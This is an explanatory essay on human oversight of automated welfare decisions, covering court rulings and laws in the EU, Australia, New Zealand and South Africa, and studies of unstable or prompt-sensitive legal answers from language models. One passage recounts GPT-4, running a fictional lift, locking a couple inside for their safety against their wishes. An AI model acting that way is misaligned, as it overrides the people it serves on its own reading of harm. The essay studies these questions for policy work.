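Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into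 Force* (2026).

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system, so a system can comply without anyone looking at a particular claim. The Act also excludes software that only executes rules defined by people. The program that pays Dutch child benefit therefore probably falls outside it, and Robodebt's averaging, which was simple division, probably would have too.

Italian judges imposed a stronger requirement without a detailed statute. In 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on software that had assigned teachers to schools, placing some teachers far from home despite their good ranking. The court accepted that agencies could use algorithms, but held that an algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision. A person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it.

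The Council of State also treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which teachers must be able to understand and judges must be able to review in full. This could help people with unclear cases more than the right to a human does. If a programmer counted every overnight guest as a resident, a judge could strike down that reading as if an official had written it in a circular, and every applicant would benefit.

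France's Constitutional Council, in its decision 2018-765 DC on a data-protection law, accepted fully automated agency decisions only under certain conditions. The agency must tell the person affected that an algorithm made the decision. It may not use sensitive data, and it may not rely on the algorithm alone when it answers an appeal. The official responsible must understand the system and its changes well enough to explain in detail how it treated that person.

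The Council concluded from this last condition that an agency may not base a decision solely on a machine-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of the person responsible. This protects the people who wrote the rules from changes they don't know about, but not from a mistaken reading that has been in the software since the first day. An agency could also approve each revision as a formality, though it would then struggle to give the explanation that the Council requires.

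### Laws that adopt the computer's answer

Australian courts have sometimes refused to recognise a computer's output as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to release him from interest on his tax debt. A majority of the Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

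Parliament can avoid that problem by giving the output legal force in advance. By 2024, Australian Acts contained 46 provisions that allowed a computer to make administrative decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to a Senate committee from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. Such provisions give claimants a valid decision that the agency cannot later disown, but a mistaken reading is also valid until someone with the power to replace it does so.

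In 2026 the government proposed a bill to use this method for decisions that call for judgement in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The Australian Government's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) stated that the bill's wider purpose was to protect a scheme that was growing at a rate nobody foresaw when it began in 2013.

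Brennan and colleagues distinguish routine from evaluative decisions using two imaginary benefits. One goes to anybody whom a database lists as a citizen, so software can check the list at least as accurately as a clerk. The other goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, and somebody has to judge how great that risk is. As introduced, the bill allowed the scheme's chief executive to use computers for both kinds of decision, including actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that something is true. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly went so far.

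The bill named provisions for automation, including ones that determine a person's support needs and funding. The minister could add any other provision of the NDIS Act by legislative instrument. If the addition involved evaluative determinations, the minister had to be satisfied that it was "appropriate". Brennan and colleagues point out that this power could in theory lead to automation of the whole scheme without another Act.

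The bill would limit automation somewhat by requiring the chief executive to write a standard operating procedure for evaluative decisions, which could confine software to their objective parts. But Parliament could not disallow that procedure. In its explanation of the bill, the government said that having a human make the final decision on a computer's recommendation was a suitable check. Brennan and colleagues found no such requirement in the bill itself, and every example the government gave of an automated decision was a rejection.

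Under the bill, the chief executive could replace a computer's decision that was not "correct or preferable", but could not delegate this power to staff. An official who spotted an obvious mistake in a claimant's file would have to refer it to the chief executive. If software made 100,000 decisions a year and 1% of them led to a request, the chief executive would receive 1,000 requests, or about four every working day. The bill did not require the chief executive to consider them.

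Brennan and colleagues also feared that ordinary internal review might become unavailable if only the chief executive could replace an automated decision, since the NDIS Act bars her from reviewing her own decisions. This risk is less clear than the lack of a staff override, because the bill provided that the replacement power did not limit other rights of review, and the ordinary reviewer would normally be a different official. They asked the government to clarify the point.

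Parliament amended the bill before it became law. The Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists a July amendment that requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This gives people notice of a system but doesn't limit what it may decide. The Senate made further changes on 18 August, but the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists none about automation, so the power to automate judgement appears to have remained in the law.

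The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as Act No. 66, dated 20 August. Its automation provisions were due to begin seven days after signing, according to People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next*.

Accounts conflict on what happened to people's appeal rights. Plan Partners, a company that manages participants' funding, reported in *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* that an amendment lets participants have automated decisions reviewed by a person. Weisenberger (2026) claimed in *Robodebt encore* that the Act "removes the right of appeal". That seems too broad, because People with Disability Australia still lists decisions on access and changes to plans as open to internal review, usually within three months. But a right to review is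 worth less if the reviewer cannot choose a different result.

That problem may arise from a different part of the NDIS reforms. Assessors are due to use a tool called I-CAN. They could not amend the funding plans it produces, but they could request a new assessment with different answers. Brennan and colleagues understood from the government's consultation papers that the appeals tribunal also could not change a plan directly and could only order another assessment. If so, a claimant could win an appeal before a human judge and then be assessed with the tool again.

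### A minister's promise in New Zealand

New Zealand passed a law on automated welfare decisions, the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill, in 2026. The social development minister, Louise Upston, said automation would apply where decisions are "straightforward and do not require discretion", and that the law also contained requirements to manage bias, ensure transparency and maintain appropriate human oversight (New Zealand Government, 2026). The Green Party (2026) said the bill allowed automation for "any and all decisions on benefits".

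Both could be right, because the Greens were describing what the bill permits and Upston was describing the ministry's plan to automate only the easy decisions. Unless the Act itself contains that limit, a later minister could automate more decisions without returning to Parliament. Section 35a gives German claimants firmer protection on this point, since the law must change before an authority can automate a discretionary decision.

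The two statements appeared on the same day in May. The Greens expected the bill's first reading that day, and Upston announced that it had passed its third. Parliament therefore seems to have taken it through all its stages quickly, which left members little time to settle which description was accurate.

Even if the Act contains Upston's limit, the ministry could still automate unclear cases. Decisions that "do not require discretion" could include every decision in which officials only interpret conditions, as they do with the heating grant. The ministry could then, in good faith, call a decision like the mother's non-discretionary and automate it.

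### A court that looked at who was excluded

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults aged 18 to 59 with almost no other means of support. It began in 2020, during the pandemic. Under later regulations, people could apply only online, and anyone with more than R624 a month failed the means test. The South African Social Security Agency checked applicants' means against government databases and their bank accounts.

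The bank check was fully automated and counted every deposit as income. Suppose a neighbour transfers R700 to a woman so that she can buy food for both households. The software counts the R700 as her income, which puts her over the limit, and refuses her the R370, even though part of the money was for the neighbour's household and she may not receive another transfer all year.

Two campaigning organisations took the government to court. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "income", which the regulations had not defined. He held that it means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other money a person regularly receives for her own benefit and has a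 legal right to. The neighbour's R700 does not count under either definition.

Twala then declared the regulations on both kinds of check invalid. The parties accepted that the government databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after their circumstances changed. The government had nevertheless argued that applicants should keep their own entries up to date, which Twala called absurd. The agency had described the bank check in its own reports as a blunt instrument.

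The right to have a person review a refusal had not solved the problem. Under the regulations, applicants could appeal to an independent tribunal appointed by the minister, but they could not submit evidence they had not given the agency when they applied. The online form had no place for extra documents, so the woman could not have shown the tribunal a message from her neighbour explaining the transfer. The government conceded in court that this appeal was too narrow and proposed a wider one to deal with the software's mistakes, but Twala thought that people who could not afford food should not have to wait for an appeal.

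He also objected to letting officials with "unfettered discretion" resolve conflicts between the bank check and the databases. He objected to the system because it excluded people who were entitled to the grant, and a human who did the same without any standard would have had the same fault.

Twala's conclusion that the government kept the checks in order to pay fewer people is easier to dispute. The government had estimated that more than 18.3 million people lacked sufficient means but had budgeted for 10.5 million, and it warned that a narrower meaning of "income" could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost. This is some evidence of that motive. But Twala also accepted that a scheme of this size faces a serious risk of fraud, which could lead an agency to keep a crude check without wanting to exclude anyone. His finding that the checks were unreasonable does not depend on his claim about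 motive.

It is also hard to tell how many people the software excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes this drop to the updated digital process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have excluded people even if officials had checked every application by hand. Gaffley also reads the case as requiring monitoring rather than banning automated decisions. That reading is better supported, since the ruling does not make such decisions inherently unlawful.

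The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the state warned that expanding the grant as Twala had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges questioned whether online-only applications unfairly exclude people without phones or internet access. The R139 billion covers more than dropping the automated checks, because Twala also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit.

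The court had still not ruled when the Department of Social Development briefed a parliamentary committee, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About eight million people were receiving the grant at the time. The department had finished work on a permanent income policy but could not finalise it until the court ruled. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends the order being appealed, so Twala's reading of "income" may in the meantime have done little for the people who needed it.

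### One unclear claim under different laws

If the mother applied for the heating grant under each of these approaches, different people would have the power to decide her claim, even with the same wording and software.

| Approach | Who first decides whether she lives alone | What she depends on if that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's section 35a | Possibly software, if the words leave no discretion | A court that checks the interpretation in full |
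| Finland's 2023 rules | An official, if the agency foresaw the difficulty | A request for correction |
| GDPR with an authorising law | Software | The safeguards in that law |
| Australia's NDIS provisions | Software, where the Act or the minister permits it | The chief executive or a review |
| The South African High Court's approach | Software, if its checks are reasonable | A court ruling on what the words mean |

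Under most of these laws, whether a person is needed depends on whether officials have discretion or whether a person was involved. Either test can miss an unclear case, because the case may involve no discretion, or the person involved may not notice that it is unclear. The Finnish test is the closest to a test of the individual case, but the agency applies it before seeing that case.

The timing of human involvement also affects how many people it reaches. Suppose software refuses 5,000 of the 10,000 unclear heating claims, and one in ten refused applicants asks for a human review. Reviewers then see 500 claims, and the software's interpretation stands in the other 4,500, regardless of the reviewers' training or authority. Referring unclear claims to an official before the decision would also reach applicants who never complain, as long as the form could identify which claims are unclear.

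A court ruling can also cover those applicants if it fixes the meaning of a word for everyone. In the English *Johnson* case on universal credit, the claimants won an exception, but the reading of the regulation didn't change. Twala changed the reading, so if his ruling survives, the agency will have to stop counting a neighbour's transfer as income for any applicant. It will still have to decide what counts as "regularly". A man who sells vegetables at the roadside in some months and earns nothing in others could fall on either side of the definition, so the agency will need either a person or a rule to decide his claim.

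## What changes when the system interprets the rules itself?

A language model would give the South African agency a third option. The agency could give the model Judge Twala's definition of income and the bank statement of the man who sells vegetables in some months and earns nothing in others, then ask whether he has an income. The model would answer, probably with a sensible paragraph of reasons, and whether the man got his R370 would depend on that answer.

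### Executing a rule and reading one

If programmers code the definition, they have to decide what "regularly" means before the first claim arrives. They might require deposits in at least six of the past twelve months. Six may be a bad choice, and it may be hard to find in old software, but it is in the code. An auditor can submit one test claim with five months of deposits and another with six, and each claim will get the same result every time it is submitted.

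A language model contains no such number. It builds its answer piece by piece, calculating which words are likely to come after the text of the rule and the file, and its reading of "regularly" forms in the process. It may read the word differently for the next claimant with the same pattern of sales, or for the same man if the agency runs his claim again.

| | Coded rule | Language model that reads the rule |
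|---|---|---|
| When a disputed word gets its meaning | Before the first claim | During each claim |
| How an auditor finds that meaning | By reading or testing the code | By running many test claims and inferring it |
| What can change it | An edit to the code | New instructions, a new version of the model, or just a second run |
| What happens to a fact nobody foresaw | The program ignores it | The model can take it into account |

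When a ministry rents a model, a vendor's update may change how the model interprets the ministry's rules, even though nobody has amended them. France's Constitutional Council objected to systems that revise their own rules without the responsible official's approval, and a vendor's update can have much the same effect.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that final human review comes too late, because officials see only the results of objectives and tradeoffs that other people fixed when they designed the system. He includes Allegheny County's child-welfare tool among systems that function as delegated authority, which seems too strong given how many of its scores the county's workers rejected. His argument fits coded rules and scoring instruments best. With a language model, designers make some choices beforehand, but others arise only when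 a claim comes in, so even a thorough review of the design would miss them.

### Why an agency might still want a model

Software with hard-coded rules would refuse a heating grant to an 80-year-old woman raising her grandson unless a programmer had anticipated a case like hers. An agency could instead give an AI model the statute, the government's explanation of its purpose, and a letter from the woman. The model might then report that the wording excludes her but the purpose seems to include her, and recommend that an official review the claim.

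A model can also give every claimant an explanation, in ordinary language, of how it interpreted the rule. The stated reasons may not match the calculation that produced the result, but a claimant can dispute them and a judge can compare them with the statute. The decision tree in the Dutch child benefit system gives parents less information than this, and even IT experts cannot trace it.

Leaving gaps for somebody else to fill is not unusual either. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, with the human agents of the common law, who act on another person's behalf. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must report back or ask for consent, or whether it may delegate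 some of the work to another agent. The user could add more terms, but each would need interpreting too.

Under the legal definition Kolt cites, an agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". A caseworker or a model can therefore fill a gap in the rules and still be an agent, provided the ministry can correct the result.

Kolt doubts, however, that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale people cannot match. A supervisor who sits beside a new caseworker for a week learns how she reads "lives alone" and can reasonably expect her to read it that way next month. Several experiments have tested whether people can expect the same consistency from a model.

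### Identical questions, different answers

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases in which a US federal appeals court had split two to one. They used a model to condense each case into five paragraphs, with the names changed and the best arguments for each side. They then asked three models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero.

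Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at greater length before answering, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received, though its temperature could not be lowered. The companies don't publish enough for outsiders to find the cause. One possibility is that different servers round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order, which could change the answer in a close case.

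These percentages overstate how often a second run would change somebody's result, because one odd answer in 20 was enough to make a question count as unstable. Two runs will disagree about 10% of the time if a model favours one party 19 times out of 20, and 42% of the time if it favours that party 14 times out of 20. The questions had also divided experienced judges, and most benefit claims are much easier. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested 12 models and found that repeated verdicts matched at least 95.54% of the time over five runs at temperature zero.

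A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the appeals experiment and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the same arguments differently on different runs. This is a good sign about their legal reasoning, but it makes human review harder. An official who received either answer would see a competent argument and have little reason to suspect that another run had produced an equally competent one for the opposite result.

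An agency could avoid the problem by running each claim only once, but then a claimant's result might depend on which run she got. It could instead save the model's first reading of "regularly" and apply it to everyone. That would restore consistency, but the agency would again have a coded rule, and the rule would come from the model alone unless someone checked it.

### Who wrote the question?

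Researchers can test stability by rewording a question as well as by repeating it word for word. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a car's navigation system counts as an "accessory". They asked GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions differed only slightly, such as by ending with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Others asked whether the policy did not cover the driver, or whether the model disagreed that it did.

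Small changes of this kind could produce completely different conclusions. The models' answers also correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 American adults who had judged the same disputes. The comparison with ordinary people is fair because US judges often interpret a legal text as ordinary speakers would understand it, and at least one federal judge has consulted language models for this purpose. A benefits agency, however, would more often want to know what a tribunal had decided.

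Purushothama and colleagues warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could exploit this sensitivity. Authority can also shift without any bad intent. A contractor who is only trying to tidy up the software may change who receives the grant by replacing "Is the applicant eligible?" with "Is there any reason to refuse the applicant?" Making the model's answers more repeatable won't necessarily help. According to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a model used as a judge can gain either stability over repeated calls or stability over rewordings while losing the other.

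### Ranking homeless households

Some allocation decisions have no clear case because there are more eligible people than places. In St. Louis, homeless households answer a questionnaire about things such as their health and where they sleep, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a vulnerability score. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) tested whether language models would rank the same households consistently.

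The records were confidential, so the researchers used two small models that could run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and deepseek-llm-7b-chat. A model compared about 40% of the possible pairs of households and chose which of each pair should get longer-term housing. The researchers combined these choices into a full ranking, then repeated the procedure to get a second one. They measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

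| Households | Llama-3-8B, first run against second | deepseek-llm-7b-chat, first run against second |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

If the city had 50 places for the 561 young people and drew two lists of 50 names by lot, about four or five people would appear on both. At a correlation of 0.03, the model's two lists might not overlap much more than that.

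The models' rankings also bore almost no relation to the official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. But this is weaker evidence about how models interpret rules than it looks, because the instructions described the two kinds of housing and asked the model to choose between them without giving it the scoring formula or any other definition of vulnerability. Some of the difference between runs may also have come from each run comparing a different random selection of pairs.

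Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, a second task with ten published pairs of households. The models mostly repeated their choice when given the same pair again. But from one pair to the next, they switched between favouring the household at greater risk of becoming homeless again and favouring the one at lower risk, unless the researchers gave them a prediction of that risk. A claimant could therefore get the same result on every run and still be unable to learn what principle decided her case.

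The official scores have serious critics, and they barely predicted which families and young people caseworkers housed. But Pokharel and colleagues point out that a political process produced the scores. Residents of St. Louis who think the formula gives too little weight to children know what to ask the city to change.

### What if all the models agree?

An agency might try to catch unclear cases by giving each claim to several models and sending it to a person only when the models disagree. A study of the Thai bar examination suggests this would miss some of the cases that matter most.

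In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essays, using the same official grading rules and model answers. On ten essays, the rules settled how to grade both the conclusion and the reasoning, and all 29 graders gave similar marks. The other five essays answered a question about company directors, and some reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided it. The grading rules don't specify how many marks to deduct for that omission. Two examiners treated such essays as good answers and gave them 6 to 8 out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2.

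The models were less divided than the examiners. On the three most disputed essays, 22 of the 26 models gave average marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and its marks were not consistently within that examiner's range. Over all 15 essays, agreement was 0.77 among three leading models and 0.36 among the examiners, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

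Anyone who looked only at the models would have concluded that the grading rules were clear. If a benefits agency relied on the models' agreement, no person would see the disputed claims, and the lenient reading would become the rule without anyone having adopted it. Choosing the model that agreed most with the agency's caseworkers would make this more likely, because it would favor the majority's reading. The majority may well be right, but a minister who knew about the minority's reading might prefer it.

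This is a small study, and its important result depends on one question and one strict examiner. It uses some of the newest models in this research, including Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, while most of the other experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since announced newer models, which may give steadier answers, but there is less reason to expect them to reproduce the minority's reading. Eight of the models also took the exam, and their scores did not predict whether they would grade like the strict examiner.

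### Rewriting a rule until the readings agree

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. The city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out because keeping them there might do more harm. GPT-4 reached opposite decisions under the same law by changing how it interpreted "harm".

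To measure such differences, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the published principles that Anthropic used to train its Claude models. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, this happened in over 85% of them.

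Some of this disagreement was probably about whether the rule applied. For example, it is hard to say whether a chatbot's soup recipe "recognises" a right to equality. A benefits statute is usually more definite, so these figures are a poor guide to how many claims a panel of models would disagree on.

He and colleagues then tried two ways to reduce the disagreement. They measured it by entropy, which is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. In one experiment they told the models how to interpret the rule, using 12 methods borrowed from courts, such as reading the words narrowly or following their broad purpose. For the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest without this guidance, though how much a method helped depended on the rule.

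An agency that chooses a method of interpretation is also choosing policy. A mother whose son stays four nights a week does not qualify for payment under a narrow reading of "lives alone", but she may under a broad one. When the researchers gave no guidance, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average. An agency that doesn't specify a method could therefore end up with a broad reading it never chose.

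In the other experiment, a small model repeatedly rewrote five of the rules, and a larger model scored each version by applying all 12 methods to it. Disagreement almost disappeared. One rule had required the chatbot to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Under the revised version, it must not "promote or condone" them, and the average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. But the revision turned a duty to oppose something into a duty not to support it, which is easier to check and requires less. A response that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. The method does not guarantee that the new wording matches what the rule's author intended, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

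A ministry that is still drafting a law could usefully run a few thousand invented households through a panel of models, see where the models disagree about who "lives alone", and ask Parliament to settle those cases. But if the ministry adopted whichever wording produced the least disagreement, software would have helped write the rule as well as apply it. The Thai results suggest that such a panel would not reveal an ambiguity that all the models resolve in the same way.

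### Priorities from the model's training

A model that interprets a rule already has priorities from its training, however carefully the rule is worded. Developers often train a model by having people, or another model, choose the better of two responses. They may supply principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", but these sometimes conflict, and whoever compares the responses has to decide which principle takes precedence.

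Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much discretion this leaves. They took pairs of responses from two collections of human judgements used in safety training and used GPT-4o to label which response, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. They call it consensus when at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. In about 15–20% of the pairs, principles conflicted by favouring different responses. The person comparing the responses had discretion in those cases and in cases where no principle favoured either response.

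People also departed from the principles when there was no conflict. In Anthropic's collection, they chose the response that went against the principles in 28.9% of the consensus cases, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's rate was 0.65%, but its choices were compared with its own interpretation of what the principles required. The human figure is also uncertain, because some people may have disagreed with GPT-4o's interpretation of what counts as cruel.

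When principles did conflict, Buyl and colleagues recorded which one took priority, then used the results to rank the principles for each model and for the people. They then calculated the share of pairs that each model ranked in the opposite order from the people. In Anthropic's collection, that share was 35.1% for GPT-4o, 36.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so GPT-4o's order differed from the human one on about 74 of them.

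These were judgements about chatbot responses, and nobody has shown that the same priorities affect decisions on benefit claims. They could matter where a statute doesn't rank two competing aims, such as protecting a claimant's privacy and checking for fraud. The ministry might assume that the model was applying ministry policy when the model's training had determined how it weighed the two aims. Park's experiments on business decisions suggest that the ministry might have trouble changing that weighting through instructions alone.

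### A minister and a board member

Two governments have gone further and publicly given an AI system an office normally held by a person. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as the minister responsible for public procurement. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Diella therefore did not legally have a minister's independent power, and Rama remained answerable for what it did.

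In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors with a vote. That vote can settle a close decision, though it cannot override a majority, and the state owns the fund and controls who sits on its board. If SKAI settled a close decision, the directors on the losing side could not question it about its reasons as they could a colleague who would later have to answer for them.

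Both descriptions date from the autumn of 2025, and neither office shows how much real authority the software has, which depends on what officials do with its output. If procurement staff award a contract to whichever bidder Diella ranks first, Rama's formal responsibility will help a losing bidder only if someone with the power to change the award examines the ranking.

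## Which arrangements keep the final say with people in practice?

Dutch parents who disputed a demand to repay childcare allowance could object to the agency and then go to an independent court. For years neither helped most of them, because the officials and judges who could have interpreted the law more leniently did not. Any design for human control therefore has to give somebody the power to overrule a decision and make that person likely to use it.

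### Hardship clauses and the Dutch childcare affair

The Dutch state paid childcare allowance in advance, and parents had to cover part of the cost themselves. If a mother could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the tax administration could reclaim the entire year's allowance. Suppose a nursery costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers 90% of it, and she can prove only €900 of her €1,200 share. If the agency applies the all-or-nothing reading, she must repay the full €10,800. If it instead counts the €11,700 she can prove was paid to the nursery, she is entitled to 90% of that, or €10,530, and must repay €270.

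Software helped to select parents for checks, but people chose the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, repeatedly upheld that reading. In October 2019 it changed course and ruled that the agency could set the allowance in proportion to what a parent had paid, and had to weigh the consequences before reclaiming money. Parliament had not rewritten the law in the meantime, so the milder reading had been available while tens of thousands of families got into trouble. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

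The allowances law had no general hardship clause until 2020. An earlier one might have saved some families, but I doubt it would have saved most. An official who believed the statute required full repayment, and who suspected the parents of fraud, would probably not have called the result unreasonable.

Judges can put some pressure on officials to use such a power. In *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?*, Miller (2023), the Ombudsman of the Australian state of New South Wales, explains that a parliament that gives an official discretion gives up some control over individual outcomes, and also forbids her to replace that discretion with rigid rules of her own. She has to stay open to exceptional cases, and if automation means she no longer does so in practice, the resulting decisions are unlawful. Even so, Australia's automatic benefit cancellations broke this principle for more than two years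 before anyone stopped them.

To check whether officials still look for cases where a rule produces an unreasonable result, a ministry could count how often they use the hardship clause. If an agency refuses 100,000 claims in a year and never uses the clause, either the rule produced no unreasonable results or officials have stopped looking for them.

### Referring unclear claims, with a written reason

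A hardship clause could help the grandmother raising a child on her pension, because the wording of the heating grant clearly excludes her. The mother whose son stays four nights a week needs someone to interpret "lives alone". Under a referral system, software decides the clear claims and sends hers to an official, who decides it and records the interpretation.

The screening program imagined earlier would send officials 32,500 of 500,000 heating claims. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take three or four full-time officials, while reviewing every claim would take 52. The program would still miss 2,000 unclear claims.

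Written reasons let rule-writers see how officials interpret their rules. One official might treat a woman as living alone, noting that her son has his own tenancy. Another might refuse a similar claim because the son sleeps at his mother's home most nights. If the agency collects these reasons, the minister can see that her rule has two readings and pick one. The payment records alone would show her only that one woman got £300 and another did not.

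When the official writes the note probably also matters. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide for American benefits agencies, cites research in which mistaken algorithmic advice influenced people less if they had already made their own judgement. The guide also recommends showing staff the claimant's original data alongside the system's analysis of it.

They also warn against making front-line staff correct the same fault indefinitely. If an algorithm regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need, somebody senior should change the algorithm. If staff suddenly overrule fewer results, managers should find out why, because the software may have improved or caseloads may have doubled, leaving staff less time to check.

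The design fails if an agency can decide to let software handle the doubtful claims. The New Zealand Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making Standard*, which the ministry reviewed in 2026, lets it automate even discretionary decisions if the person accountable for the process has addressed or accepted the legal risks. The minister had promised to automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. The standard requires automated decisions to be lawful, but within the law it lets a manager choose whether to automate discretionary ones.

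### An appeal that can replace the result

The same standard is better on appeals. It requires that people conduct the review and have the power to correct the decision, and it lets them look beyond the automated part of the process. Suppose software stops a woman's benefit because a database still lists a partner who has moved out. A reviewer confined to the automated step could only confirm that the database lists him, but one who can look further could accept his new tenancy agreement as evidence and restore her benefit. South Africa's grant tribunal could not have done this because it could not consider new evidence.

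The ministry's standard does not require these reviewers to be independent of the ministry and leaves that question to other law. Independence helps because an agency may be reluctant to admit that its interpretation was wrong, but it is not always enough. The Dutch Council of State was independent and still agreed for years with the agency whose decisions it reviewed.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report a related problem in the United States, where hearing officers often defer to an algorithm or have no other criteria to apply. For example, a regulation might once have required officers to ask whether a man could wash and dress himself safely. If a new regulation sets his hours of care by his score, an officer who thinks 12 hours is too few has no legal basis for awarding 20. An appeal can therefore correct the algorithm's result only if the law contains a separate standard, such as enough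 care to live safely at home.

Few people appeal, so appeals cost little per claim the software decides but leave most mistakes uncorrected. Some claimants give up. Others never suspect a mistake because, as Miller points out, an automated error will not necessarily be obvious to any particular person it affects.

### Audits that include people who never complained

An agency can look for those errors by drawing claims at random, contested or not, and having staff decide each one again without seeing the first result. The software decided 0.2% of heating claims using a reading of the rules that nobody in authority had chosen. A random sample of 1,500 heating claims would include about three of these and has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing the sample would take one official most of a year at an hour per claim.

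The auditors would also have to recognise the mistake. If the application form had only two boxes, the file records a clear answer and the second decision will match the first, so somebody has to phone the applicant and ask who sleeps at the house. Auditors also need to know which version of the software decided the claim, and Miller recommends keeping records of versions and updates for this reason.

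Three errors in 1,500 would be a poor guide to the total, since they are consistent with anything from about 200 to about 2,900 mistakes among the 500,000 claims. They are mainly useful for revealing the misreading, after which the agency can search for everyone in the same position. American unemployment agencies already audit random samples of their decisions, so the method is practical on a large scale. However, it gives nobody a new power, and it doesn't increase a minister's control if the minister ignores the findings.

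New Zealand's standard requires regular monitoring in proportion to the risk, and a compliance review at least every three years. The whole episode of unlawful cancellations in Australia would have fitted between two reviews three years apart.

### Publishing the rules and the code

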